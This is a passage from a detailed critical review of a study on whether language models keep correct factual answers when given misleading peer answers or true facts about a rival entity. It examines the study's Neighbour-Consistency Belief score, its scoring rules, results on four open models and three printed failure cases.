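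The paper omits two more details that affect how to read the results. The researchers test up to ten items of interference, but most questions have no more than five misleading neighbour facts. Any number of peers can repeat "Leibniz", but most questions don't have ten different facts to use, and the paper does not explain whether some facts appear twice. The main table also has one set of columns for peers and one for documents, without separating the conflict and misleading versions. In the notes to their code, Xu and colleagues pair peer pressure with misleading entities and source credibility with misleading neighbour facts. If the table follows this pairing, its peer columns show the effect of false answers and its document columns show the effect of true facts about a rival. The table could instead average the two versions.

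### Scoring the answers

A model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, extracts the answer from each of the 30 responses to a target question, and a program removes punctuation and capital letters. Replies such as "I don't know" count as invalid, as do empty ones. If *n* is the number of responses and *V* is the set of valid ones, then

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|V|}{n}.$$

Accuracy uses only the valid responses. Writing *g* for the correct answer and *e* for an extracted answer,

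$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of } e \in V \text{ such that } g \text{ contains } e \text{ or } e \text{ contains } g}{|V|}.$$

If there are no valid responses, accuracy is zero. A response counts as correct if its text contains the correct answer or is contained in it, so "Newton" matches "Isaac Newton" and vice versa. Researchers therefore don't have to list every form of a name, but the rule sometimes accepts a wrong answer. For example, it accepts "Kamehameha I" when the correct answer is "Kamehameha IV", because the longer name contains the shorter one. Such errors are most likely when the rival's name resembles the right one, and they make a model look more resistant to misleading facts than it is.

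An answer that names both men could also pass, because "Leibniz and Newton" contains "Newton". Wei and colleagues grade SimpleQA more strictly, and mark "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" as incorrect when the right answer is the Dutch footballer Wout Weghorst.

Leaving refusals out of the accuracy figure can change which model seems better. Suppose that two models each give 30 responses to the *Principia* question after reading about Leibniz:

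| | "Newton" | "Leibniz" | No answer | Accuracy | Coverage | Correct share of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 2 | 18 | 83% | 40% | 33% |
| Model B | 24 | 6 | 0 | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Model A has the higher accuracy, although it gives the right answer less than half as often as the other model. It also gives fewer wrong answers, so it might be the better choice where a mistake would do serious harm. But it answered "Newton" every time without the added text and only a third of the time with it, and its accuracy of 83% doesn't reflect most of that drop.

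Wei and colleagues report accuracy on all SimpleQA questions and accuracy on attempted questions, and the two measures rank two 2024 models differently. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly, against 28.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was ahead on the questions each model attempted, by 44.5% to 38.0%, because it declined to answer about a third of all questions.

For a single question, multiplying accuracy by coverage gives the share of all responses that are correct. This works only roughly for a whole test, because Xu and colleagues calculate accuracy for each question and then average it, so a question with one valid response counts as much as one with 30. If a model correctly answers "Newton" once and refuses 29 times, its accuracy on that question is 100%. If it had refused all 30 times, its accuracy would be zero.

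## The theory that surrounding knowledge protects an answer

Xu and colleagues collect neighbour facts to test an explanation of why some answers that a model knows well survive interference and others don't. They propose that an answer resists misleading context better if the model also has coherent knowledge of the entity it names than if the model has memorised the answer in isolation. In their example, the model was asked who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. It named Marcelo Viana every time without context, but switched to Jacob Palis after six invented peers gave that name. They argue that a model that knew more about Viana's career would be less likely to confuse the two.

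Suppose two models both answer "Newton" 30 times out of 30 when asked who wrote the *Principia*. One can also state that he held a chair at Cambridge and ran the Royal Mint, while the other can state little more than the title and the name. The theory predicts that the second model will switch to Leibniz more often when misleading context is added.

### Support from psychology and knowledge editing

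Xu and colleagues cite research on human memory, which they summarize as showing that people store knowledge as networks of connected facts and that this helps them resist misleading information. The works they cite only loosely support the claim about resistance. Abelson (1979), in *Differences Between Belief and Knowledge Systems*, discusses seven features that distinguish beliefs from knowledge, such as the varying certainty with which people hold beliefs. Anderson and Hanslmayr (2014), in *Neural mechanisms of motivated forgetting*, review how people keep unwanted memories out of mind. *Controlling unwanted memories* (2025) describes a standard experiment on this, in which people learn pairs of unrelated words, then see one word from a pair and try not to think of the other. Because the words are unrelated, the experiment can't test whether related knowledge protects a memory.

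Other memory research bears more directly on the theory and partly contradicts it. *Experience Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Reder, Paynter and colleagues, 2007) reviews the "fan effect", in which the more facts people have studied about a concept, the more slowly and less accurately they recognise any one of them. After learning new facts about famous people such as Napoleon, participants also took longer to confirm things they had already known about them.

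The fan effect disappears when the facts share a theme, such as several sentences about a man christening a ship. Reder and colleagues explain that people can then judge whether a sentence fits the theme without searching for the exact fact. The effect returns when the false test sentences also fit the theme. Similarly, knowing that the author was a mathematician of the 1680s does not help a model choose between Newton and Leibniz, so it needs the specific fact. Strong background knowledge can also cause errors. *How to optimize knowledge construction in the brain* (2020) links overly strong knowledge structures to false memories.

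Xu and colleagues also draw on knowledge editing, in which researchers change a fact stored in a model. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods can update an isolated fact but often fail on questions that combine it with other facts. For example, a model edited to name Leibniz as the author of the *Principia* might still give Newton's birthplace, Lincolnshire, when asked where the book's author was born. A model can therefore store a fact without connecting it to the rest of its knowledge, but it doesn't follow that misleading context is more likely to change the model's answer about such a fact.

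### From two hidden states to a score

To turn the theory into a score, Xu and colleagues suppose that a model is in one of two hidden states for each fact. In the structured state, it has coherent knowledge of the entity and answers related questions correctly. In the unstructured state, it has memorised the fact in isolation and may get related questions wrong. The same model could be in the structured state for a fact about Newton and the unstructured state for one about Viana.

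Researchers can't observe the state, so they have to infer it from the model's answers. Write *S* for the structured state, *U* for the unstructured state, *T* for a correct answer to the target question, and *A* for correct answers to all *m* neighbour questions. The rule for updating on evidence then gives

$$\frac{P(S \mid T, A)}{P(U \mid T, A)} = \underbrace{\frac{P(T, A \mid S)}{P(T, A \mid U)}}_{\text{Bayes factor } K} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(U)}.$$

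The left side is the posterior odds (after seeing the answers), and the last fraction is the prior odds (before). The Bayes factor *K* measures how much more likely these answers are in the structured state, and it splits into two parts:

$$K = \frac{P(A \mid T, S)}{P(A \mid T, U)} \times \frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(T \mid U)}.$$

Xu and colleagues simplify this with two assumptions. One is equal baseline accuracy, which means that the model answers the target question correctly about as often in either state, so the last fraction is 1. They justify this by supposing that the model answers the target question and all the neighbour questions correctly with probability 1. But if that were true in both states, *K* would also be 1, because correct neighbour answers would be certain either way. A simpler approach is to restrict the prior odds to questions that the model answers correctly every time,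 since the main test uses only those. The last fraction is then unnecessary.

Conditional independence means that, in the structured state and given a correct target answer, getting one neighbour question right doesn't make it more likely that the model gets another right. The probabilities can then be multiplied:

$$P(A \mid T, S) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(A_i \mid T, S),$$

where *A*<sub>*i*</sub> is a correct answer to neighbour question *i*. Xu and colleagues argue that asking each question in a separate prompt makes this approximately true. Separate prompts do stop one answer from influencing the next. They don't help if two questions rely on the same knowledge, as "Was Isaac Newton alive in 1687?" and "Was Isaac Newton alive in 1690?" would.

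They assume each probability in this product is close to 1. For the unstructured state, they assume a low chance level *p* for each neighbour and multiply these too, which again requires independence. The Bayes factor is then roughly 1/*p*<sup>*m*</sup>, which grows quickly with the number of neighbours.

The researchers can't calculate the posterior odds directly, so they use how often the model answers correctly in repeated samples, drawing 10 for each neighbour question. The Neighbour-Consistency Belief score is

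$$\text{NCB} = \hat{p}_{\text{target}} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}_i\right)^{1/m},$$

where each $\hat{p}$ is the share of correct answers to that question. The second part is the geometric mean of the neighbour frequencies. Suppose that a model always answers the target question correctly and gets four neighbour questions right 100%, 100%, 90% and 20% of the time. Its score is

$$1.0 \times (1.0 \times 1.0 \times 0.9 \times 0.2)^{1/4} \approx 0.65.$$

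An ordinary average of the four frequencies would be 0.775, so the geometric mean penalises the weak neighbour more. A single neighbour at zero makes the score zero, so a small change in one neighbour can change the score a lot. If a model gets seven of eight neighbours right every time and the eighth right in one sample out of ten, its score is about 0.75, but it drops to 0 if the model gets the eighth wrong in all ten samples. A model with a true success rate of 10% on that question would get all ten wrong about 35% of the time.

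The score also departs from the derivation, in which eight correct neighbours are much stronger evidence than three (the Bayes factors are 256 and 8 if the chance level is 0.5). The NCB score is 1 in both cases because taking the *m*th root removes the effect of the number of neighbours. Although the name refers to consistency, the score measures the model's accuracy on related facts and doesn't check whether its answers are consistent with one another.

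### How much correct neighbours prove

The derivation depends heavily on the chance level. The table gives the Bayes factor for eight correct neighbours, which is about the average number in the dataset. It assumes that a model in the structured state never gets a neighbour wrong. The last column also assumes even prior odds between the states.

| Chance of getting each neighbour right in the unstructured state | Bayes factor | Probability of the structured state |
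|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 256 | 99.6% |
| 0.7 | 17 | 94.5% |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 69.9% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 60.1% |

Eight correct answers are nearly conclusive evidence of the structured state when the chance level is 0.5. When it is 0.9, they are weak evidence, raising the odds of that state by a factor of only 2.3. The factor falls to 1.5 if a model in that state gets each neighbour right 95% of the time instead of always.

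Random guessing would give a success rate of 0.5 on the yes-or-no questions and a third on the multiple-choice ones. But a model seldom has to guess at random about a well-known entity. A rough idea of when Newton lived is enough to tell whether he was alive in 1687. In the multiple-choice questions, the target entity is always the correct option, so picking the most famous name could often work. The lower rows of the table are therefore probably more realistic for famous entities.

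A habit of answering "yes" could also raise the score. Xu and colleagues print five neighbour questions alongside their examples of failures, and the correct answer to all five is "yes". The model got four of them wrong, so it showed no such habit there. But a model with that habit would get many such questions right together, which also breaks the independence assumption.

A wrong answer to a neighbour question is also ambiguous. In the example about the Queen's Medical Center, the model first answered that Queen Emma "played a significant role in establishing the hospital", but answered "no" when asked separately "Is Emma remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii?" Xu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't connect Emma with the founding, although its first answer did. The neighbour question leaves out the word "Queen", so the model may not have identified Emma as Queen Emma.

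The Bayesian calculation can allow for an occasional mistake like this. Suppose that each neighbour has a 95% chance of a correct answer in the structured state and 50% in the unstructured state. Seven correct answers and one wrong one then give a Bayes factor of about 9 in favour of the structured state. But if the model gives the same eight answers in all ten samples, its NCB score is zero.

### Checks with fewer neighbours and different weights

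Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of equal baseline accuracy may fail in subjects with little training data. They also accept that neighbours with overlapping reasoning could violate the independence assumption, although they say their selection of questions minimises this. They say NCB is robust to changes in the number of neighbours or the chance level, but they report checks only for the number of neighbours. Changing the chance level could not alter the score, since the formula doesn't contain it.

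To check the NCB score, they recalculated it from a random 20%, 40% or 80% of each question's neighbours, rounding up. At 20%, a question with eight neighbours keeps only two. Models still did better overall under interference on the top 35% of questions by NCB than on the bottom 35%. The result was similar when they doubled the weight of one of the three neighbour types.

These checks suggest that the score doesn't depend on a particular choice of neighbours, and that researchers could calculate it with less computation. They are less helpful for the theory. If two random neighbours separate the questions about as well as eight, the score may reflect something general about the entity, such as its fame, rather than a network of connected knowledge. The weighting check also doesn't remove any type of question, so it can't show how much of the result comes from easy yes-or-no answers.

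### Predictions about true facts and the rival explanations

The theory applies most directly to false context. If a document states that Leibniz ran the Royal Mint, a model that knows Newton ran it has a reason to distrust the document. "Leibniz came from Leipzig" is true, so the model has no reason to reject it. Knowledge about Newton could help only indirectly, perhaps by making "Newton" a stronger answer. Xu and colleagues still expect high-scoring answers to resist misleading neighbour facts better, but they don't explain how the protection works. The score also leaves out knowledge of the rival, which could help or hurt. Knowing which books Leibniz wrote might help a model rule him out, or it might make his name come up more readily.

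A simpler explanation is that mentioning a name makes a model more likely to repeat it. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for whole sentences, including false ones. Repetition could produce the same pattern if high-scoring answers are more probable to begin with, and 30 correct samples can hide that difference. Suppose Leibniz is the only rival answer to Newton, and mentioning him multiplies the odds on his name by 20. A model that gave Newton 99.99% before the mention would still give him 99.8% after it, while a model that gave him 95% would then give him about 49%. Before the mention, the second model would still have had a 21% chance of answering "Newton" in all 30 samples.

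Fame could also produce the pattern. Training data contains more text about famous entities, so a model is likely to know both the target fact and the neighbour facts, and to have a stronger answer. In Xu and colleagues' ratings, high NCB is associated with more popular subjects. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) found that context generally had less influence on answers about familiar entities than about invented ones, and this gap tended to grow with model size. But *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) found little difference overall between real and invented entities.

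Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, compared countries that differ in how often their names appear in ordinary text. They gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. In 17 models, answers came from memory more often when the country was mentioned more frequently, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such relation. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models with far more training data may store even rare entities firmly, or that their frequency measure may not match the text those models learned from. Countries also cover a narrow range of fame, since even the least-mentioned country is better known than many of the people in trivia questions.

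The same experiments show that resistance depends on more than the stored fact. Changing only the wording of the question, from "What is the capital of…?" to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of…", could shift the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. The model knows the same facts about a country under both wordings, so those facts can't explain the shift.

### A test that controls for the strength of the answer

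To separate the effect of surrounding knowledge from the strength of an answer, researchers need to compare facts to which a model assigns about the same probability. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) did this with a different measure in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They based it on a philosophical theory in which a belief is stable if it stays probable given anything else that the person doesn't reject. A model might assign equal probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be less stable than its belief about Paris.

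They trained a classifier, called a probe, to estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. The probe also read combined statements of the form "Given *x*, *c*", where *c* is a claim that the model believes and *x* is another statement that it doesn't reject. The stability of *c* is

$$\gamma(c) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ for which } P(c \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x},$$

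where *t* is the lowest probability that the probe gives to any statement it classes as a belief. In the set about city locations, most *x* concern other cities, so the measure partly captures how easily out-of-scope statements weaken a belief. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical uses of drugs, although Dies and colleagues warn that the absolute values depend on the method of measurement.

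They then paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. They tested 12 models, released in 2024 and early 2025, on all three subjects. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the probability of the model's first answer moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. The typical difference was only one to three percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations, was entirely above zero in 11, and was entirely below zero in one. The measure counts movement in either direction, so a larger value does not necessarily mean a model gave up its answer.

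This is modest evidence that a belief's relation to other beliefs matters beyond its own probability. It doesn't rule out fame as an explanation, because the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, and Dies and colleagues note that a shared property of the statements could be responsible. The simulated user also openly disagreed with the model, so the experiment did not test whether surrounding knowledge protects an answer from true facts about a rival.

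## Results of the stress test on four models

Xu and colleagues predict that a model will keep a correct answer under pressure more often if it also knows facts related to that answer. They tested this on four models that anyone can download: Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and two versions of Qwen3-30B, all from Alibaba, and OLMo-2-32B-Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI. One of the Qwen3 versions, called Thinking, always writes out its reasoning before it answers. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, have 30 to 32 billion parameters and are far behind the leading models of late 2026.

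All four models kept their answers under interference more often when those answers had high Neighbour-Consistency Belief (NCB) scores. It is much harder to tell how much of the damage came from true facts about a rival, because most of the published numbers either concern false answers or combine both kinds of text.

### The pilot study

Accuracy fell most in the pilot study on the ordinary Qwen3-30B. Xu and colleagues kept the questions that the model answered correctly in all 30 samples. They give the number as 995 in the text and 955 in a figure, so one is probably a misprint. They then preceded each question with an invented conversation in which several other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, and accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

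In the example about Marcelo Viana, the six agents name Jacob Palis but give no true facts about him. The pilot therefore measures the effect of conflicting context from a unanimous group, and the 33.8% figure does not estimate the effect of misleading neighbour facts.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with a later result on the same model. In the main study, when six peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, the model still answered 62% of low-NCB questions and 81% of high-NCB questions correctly. If these are the two groups of 250 questions used elsewhere, that is equivalent to about 357 correct answers. This would be 36% of the pilot's 995 questions, even if the model had failed all the others.

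The pilot must have differed from the main study in its questions, prompt or scoring, but Xu and colleagues don't explain how. They also don't specify how many peers the pilot used. The pilot covered more questions, since the group sizes in the main study imply only about 700 to 750 perfect answers for Qwen3. The main study's figures are the safer guide to how Qwen3 responds to a unanimous false answer.

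### The main comparison

For the main study, the researchers kept only those of their 2,000 questions that each model answered perfectly. They ranked these by NCB score and compared the top and bottom 5%, 20% and 35%. Every remaining question has a perfect target score, so the ranking depends only on the neighbour questions.

The table gives the accuracy drop after a single item of interference for the 35% groups, as a percentage of the accuracy without context.

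| Model | Questions per group | Peers, low NCB | Peers, high NCB | Documents, low NCB | Documents, high NCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 233 | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 250 | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 161 | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 215 | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

Low-scoring questions lost 1.5 to 2 times as much accuracy as high-scoring ones. But the high-scoring questions still lost 11% to 19%, so knowing the surrounding facts gives partial protection at best.

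Xu and colleagues report no error margins, but treating each question as a single pass or fail gives a cautious estimate. Qwen3's accuracy after peer interference was 70.8% in the low group and 82.4% in the high group, a gap of 11.6 points with a 95% margin of about 7 points either way. By the same method, all eight gaps in the table remain above zero after subtracting their margins.

The next table shows how many more points the low group lost than the high group under peer interference. If the score measures something real, this gap should widen as the groups become more extreme. The results for the 5% groups are much less reliable because each group contains only 27 to 36 questions.

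| Model | 35% groups | 20% groups | 5% groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 | 14.6 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 11.2 | 17.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 11.3 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 9.6 | 10.4 | 15.9 |

The gap widened for three models. Qwen3 had the most extreme result, scoring 49.0% on its 36 lowest-scoring questions and 87.7% on its 36 highest-scoring ones. The gap nearly disappeared for the Thinking version, but with 27 questions per group the margin of error is about 19 points, so this result is inconclusive. The pattern reversed in another small group. When OLMo-2 answered again after being given a document, it lost 5.5% on its lowest-scoring 5% of questions and 8.9% on its highest-scoring 5%, a difference of about one question in 31.

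A question scores zero if the model misses even one neighbour in all ten samples, so many questions may tie at the bottom. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they chose among tied questions for the lowest groups.

The accuracy drop also counts every wrong answer, whether or not it names the rival. Switching from Newton to Leibniz, the rival, lowers accuracy as much as switching from Newton to Robert Hooke. The study doesn't report a lure rate, which would count only switches to the rival.

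### How much of this concerns true facts

The main table does not separate misleading neighbour facts from conflicting context. In the notes to their code, Xu and colleagues pair false answers with peers and true facts with documents. If the table follows this pairing, a single true fact about a rival lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 24.3% on low-scoring questions and 14.6% on high-scoring ones.

Another set of results counts against that reading. When peers give only false answers, Qwen3's accuracy falls from 76% to 60% on low-NCB questions and from 90% to 80% on high-NCB ones as the number of peers grows from one to ten. The table's peer columns also use one peer, so they should match the starting values, but they show 70.8% and 82.4%. The columns therefore seem to include something besides false answers, unless they come from a different run.

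These figures may be averages of the false and true versions. If so, Qwen3's accuracy after a peer's true fact would be about 66% and 75%, lower than after a peer's false answer. Xu and colleagues would presumably have reported such a remarkable result. The mismatch more likely means that the table is unclear than that true facts do more harm.

The remaining evidence on misleading neighbour facts alone includes almost no numbers. Xu and colleagues write that the contrast between high and low scores is "more pronounced" when peers supply these facts, and that low-scoring questions decline sharply as the facts accumulate. They plot the conflicting and misleading versions separately on radar charts, where the high-scoring questions cover a larger area overall, but they don't print the values. The tests of source credibility seem to use only true facts, because all three published templates have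 a slot for true facts. All three failures printed in full also follow true statements about a rival, although Xu and colleagues label one of them false.

These results suggest that true facts about a rival can overturn a well-known answer and that low-scoring answers are easier to overturn. They don't establish how often this happens.

### More peers, one truthful peer and more credible sources

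In the series with false answers, the first peer caused much of the drop in accuracy. Qwen3's accuracy on low-scoring questions fell from nearly 100% to 76% after one false answer, and nine more peers lowered it by only another 16 points. On high-scoring questions, the first peer lowered accuracy by about 10 points and the next nine lowered it by another 10.

A second series always used six peers but varied how many were wrong. When all six gave the correct answer, accuracy was 97% on low-scoring questions and 98% on high-scoring ones. The prompt format or the automatic scoring may have caused these errors, as well as some of the errors in the other conditions. However, this loss of two or three points is small compared with the fall to 62% and 81% when all six peers were wrong.

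Accuracy improved markedly when five peers were wrong and one was right. Xu and colleagues compare this with Asch's experiments, in which people conformed less once a single other person broke with the majority. But accuracy could also have improved for a simpler reason, because the truthful peer puts "Newton" into the prompt, where the model can copy it, and removes one mention of "Leibniz". Testing a dissenting peer who gives a third name, such as Hooke, would show whether breaking the majority helps by itself.

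Moving the truthful peer among the six places in the list barely changed accuracy or coverage, for either high- or low-scoring questions. This rules out one trivial explanation, that the model repeats the last answer it reads.

Accuracy was lower when the facts came from a more credible source (a technology blog or a biography in *Nature*) than from an anonymous forum post. The drop was larger on low-scoring questions. The source of a true fact about the rival shouldn't matter, so the wording of the templates may explain the difference. The forum template, for example, includes a warning that the user provided no sources, which could prompt the model to ignore the passage.

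### Model size

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. At every size, interfering context reduced performance less on high-scoring questions than on low-scoring ones, and the difference showed no clear trend with size.

They conclude that larger models are not necessarily more truthful. This is hard to judge if each model is tested on its own set of questions that it answers perfectly, as in the main study. A small model's set would probably contain mostly famous facts, while a large model's would also include obscure ones that are easier to dislodge. The large model could then resist interference better on every question both can answer and still show the same average drop. A fairer comparison would use only questions that every model in the series answers perfectly.

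### Step-by-step reasoning and reflection

The researchers also tried two prompting methods meant to make a model reason more. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In reflection, it answers, then receives a second message asking it to reconsider.

The table shows how many points each method added to or subtracted from the accuracy drop for the 35% groups. A plus sign means the model lost more accuracy than when it answered directly.

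| Model | Interference | Reasoning, low NCB | Reasoning, high NCB | Reflection, low NCB | Reflection, high NCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Peers | +5.9 | +4.4 | −2.7 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Documents | +5.4 | +3.5 | +0.4 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | Peers | −1.1 | +1.5 | −12.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Documents | +16.1 | +19.3 | −8.9 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | Peers | not tested | not tested | −7.2 | −5.1 |
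| Qwen3-30B Thinking | Documents | not tested | not tested | −6.8 | −6.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Peers | +4.7 | +4.9 | −10.4 | −6.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Documents | +3.3 | +10.1 | −4.8 | −1.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning increased the loss in 33 of 36 comparisons across the three group sizes, a more consistent effect than Xu and colleagues suggest when they call it unstable. All three exceptions involve Qwen3 answering low-scoring questions after peer interference. The 36 results are not independent, because the bottom 5% also belongs to the bottom 20% and 35%, but telling these models to reason first clearly did not protect them from interference.

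The largest increase was in Qwen3's answers after a document, where the drop on high-scoring questions went from 14.6% to 33.9%. One possible reason is that the model repeats the rival's name several times while reasoning about the document, before it answers. Xu and colleagues don't print any of the reasoning, so this is a guess.

The comparison also lacks a control for the effect of reasoning. The study gives one baseline accuracy for each group and doesn't report accuracy when the model reasons without interfering text. If reasoning alone leads a model to replace some correct answers with wrong ones, these errors appear in the table as effects of the context.

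The Thinking model's losses were mostly similar to those of the other models or smaller, which suggests that reasoning need not be harmful. It was trained to reason before answering, whereas the others were only instructed to. But it was also tested on a smaller set of questions that it knew perfectly, about 460, and misleading context may have been less likely to change its answers to these.

With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3's accuracy fell as the number of interfering items rose from about one to three, then partly recovered at around seven to nine. Xu and colleagues compare this to social judgment theory, developed by the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland. According to the theory, people reject a message that is too far from what they already believe, so a moderate message can persuade them more than an extreme one.

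The comparison fits false answers better than true facts. Nine peers who all name Leibniz might look suspicious, but nine true statements about his life contradict what the model knows no more than three do. Xu and colleagues cite the rise from 14.6% to 33.9% as an example of the pattern, but that figure compares direct answers with reasoned ones after a single item of interference, so it isn't evidence of a recovery at larger amounts.

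Reflection worked much better. It reduced the loss in 43 of 48 comparisons, left it unchanged in one and increased it in four, all of them for Qwen2.5 after a document. For Qwen3's low-scoring questions under peer interference, it cut the drop from 28.8% to 16.0%.

When asked to reconsider, Qwen3 must have corrected more wrong answers than it abandoned right ones. Always switching to the other name can't explain the gains, because Qwen3 answered about 71% of those low-scoring questions correctly at first and would have ended with at most 29%.

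Some of the gain could still come from models responding to the second message by declining to answer the questions they are least sure of, which would raise their accuracy on the rest. Xu and colleagues don't report coverage separately for reflection in the text, so it is hard to say how much this contributed.

### Popularity, difficulty and abstentions

High- and low-scoring questions differ in popularity and difficulty, as well as in how much the model knows about their neighbours. Xu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rate the questions' popularity and difficulty from 1 to 10. The median popularity was about 7 for high-scoring questions and about 4 for low-scoring ones, and the high-scoring questions were also easier. The main comparison is therefore partly between famous facts and obscure ones.

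Xu and colleagues see this as consistent with their theory that a model tends to memorise an obscure fact without the related knowledge, which makes its answer fragile. But fame alone could produce the same pattern, since a model is likely to have both a more secure answer and more neighbour knowledge for a famous entity.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by comparing high- and low-scoring questions with the same popularity rating, or by testing whether popularity alone predicts which answers stay correct under interference. Xu and colleagues report neither check. The second would also be useful in practice, because a popularity rating takes one request to a model, while an NCB score takes about 78 answers to neighbour questions, plus the work of writing and checking those questions. If the rating predicted failures equally well, there would be little reason to calculate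 the score.

Matching questions by the probability of the answer would be an even stricter test. Dies and colleagues did this with their own measure of stability and found typical differences of only one to three percentage points. They measured shifts in probability rather than lost answers, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the gaps of about ten points here, but their results suggest that some of these gaps would shrink with such matching.

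Abstentions affect the results in the opposite direction for at least one model. Qwen3 Thinking declined to answer low-scoring questions more often than high-scoring ones, which Xu and colleagues did not see in the other models. The accuracy figures exclude these abstentions. Suppose the model answered 80% of the low-scoring questions and 95% of the high-scoring ones. Given its accuracies of 77.3% and 88.1% under peer interference, it would have answered about 62% and 84% of all questions in the two groups correctly, a gap of 22 points instead of 11.

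Those two coverage figures are invented, but counting every abstention as a lost answer would clearly make low-scoring questions look more fragile for this model.

### Three failures in detail

Xu and colleagues print three examples in full to illustrate how missing neighbour knowledge leads to failure. They chose them from questions with a self-consistency above 0.8, a looser standard than the perfect self-consistency required in the main study. Each example shows one wrong response after interference, but not how many of the 30 responses were wrong.

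In one question, the model had to name the single from *Moon Safari*, the debut album of the French duo Air, that was on the soundtrack of the 1999 film *10 Things I Hate About You*. The correct answer is "Sexy Boy". Without context the model's self-consistency was 0.87, or about 26 of 30 responses, so this question would not have qualified for the main table. The model also got two neighbour questions wrong, answering that the song was not on the album and that it did not come out before 1999.

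The interfering text states that "Kelly Watch the Stars", another single from the same album, did not win a particular Grammy award, and cites a biography in *Nature* as the source. The model then answers "Kelly Watch the Stars". Failing to win an award gives no reason to connect a song with a film, so the example fits the idea that mentioning a rival answer can be enough to mislead the model.

This one wrong response is weak evidence on its own, though. Without any context, the model already gave an answer other than "Sexy Boy" in about four of 30 responses, and the wrong response with context could be another of these. Xu and colleagues say the model doubted its first answer "when faced with majority consensus", but this prompt contains only a single document, so there is no majority.

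In the example about the Queen's Medical Center, the model first says that King Kamehameha IV founded it with his wife, Queen Emma. After a peer correctly states that Queen Victoria reigned over the United Kingdom, the model names Victoria as the co-founder instead.

This is the closest of the three to a pure test of misleading neighbour facts, since the only interference is one true statement about a rival. But the question also changes. The version without context names Kamehameha IV and calls the queen his co-founder. The version with context refers only to "the fourth monarch of Hawaii", so the model has to identify him before it can identify his wife. It wrongly names Kamehameha III, which removes its most direct link to Emma, and Victoria is the only queen named in the prompt.

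The mention of Victoria probably explains why the model chose her in particular. But the model might not have answered "Emma" even if Victoria had been left out. Asking the reworded question with no context would settle this, but Xu and colleagues don't report doing so.

The versions with context may be the original questions from the source datasets, before the researchers had them rewritten to be clearer. Accuracy was 97% to 98% with six truthful peers, but this doesn't rule out the same change in wording throughout the main study, because those peers supplied the answer however the question was worded.

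The last example is a question about which city in Waldo County, Maine, the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad began in. The answer is Belfast. The interfering text presents "Belfast is located in Waldo County" as a widely repeated claim, then states that "verified records" place Burnham Junction in Waldo County. The model changes its answer to Burnham Junction.

Xu and colleagues label this as conflicting context, but the supposedly false statement is true. Waldo County lists Burnham as one of its 25 towns. Maine Memory Network's archive entry for the photograph *View at Burnham, ca. 1915* describes Burnham Junction as the railroad's northern terminus. Burnham, the rival answer, is therefore in the right county and at the other end of the right line. The word "city" rules it out most clearly, since Belfast is the only city in the county.

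Xu and colleagues argue that the model wrongly treated Belfast as outside Waldo County and so chose a place that met the condition. When asked separately whether Belfast is in the county, the model answered "no". But its first answer described Belfast as "located in Waldo County", though it may have copied this from the question. The word "However", which makes the two true statements look incompatible, could also have caused the switch.

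The error comes from making false statements by swapping names, which works only if the fact doesn't also hold for the rival, as the Newton example shows:

| True statement about Newton | With Leibniz's name instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newton ran the Royal Mint. | Leibniz ran the Royal Mint. | False |
| Newton was a mathematician. | Leibniz was a mathematician. | True |
| Newton was alive in 1687. | Leibniz was alive in 1687. | True |

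A good misleading entity resembles the right answer in period, place and occupation, so the two share many facts, and more of the swapped sentences stay true when they should be false. A less similar entity would produce more false sentences but a weaker test.

A better solution is to check each swapped sentence. The researchers already had a blind solver and a model with web search to test whether neighbour facts were true, and could have used both to discard swapped sentences that were not false. Without such a check, the document conflict condition contains an unknown number of true statements about the rival, so its results don't measure the effect of false documents alone.

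## Experiments that match true facts about something else with false ones about the target

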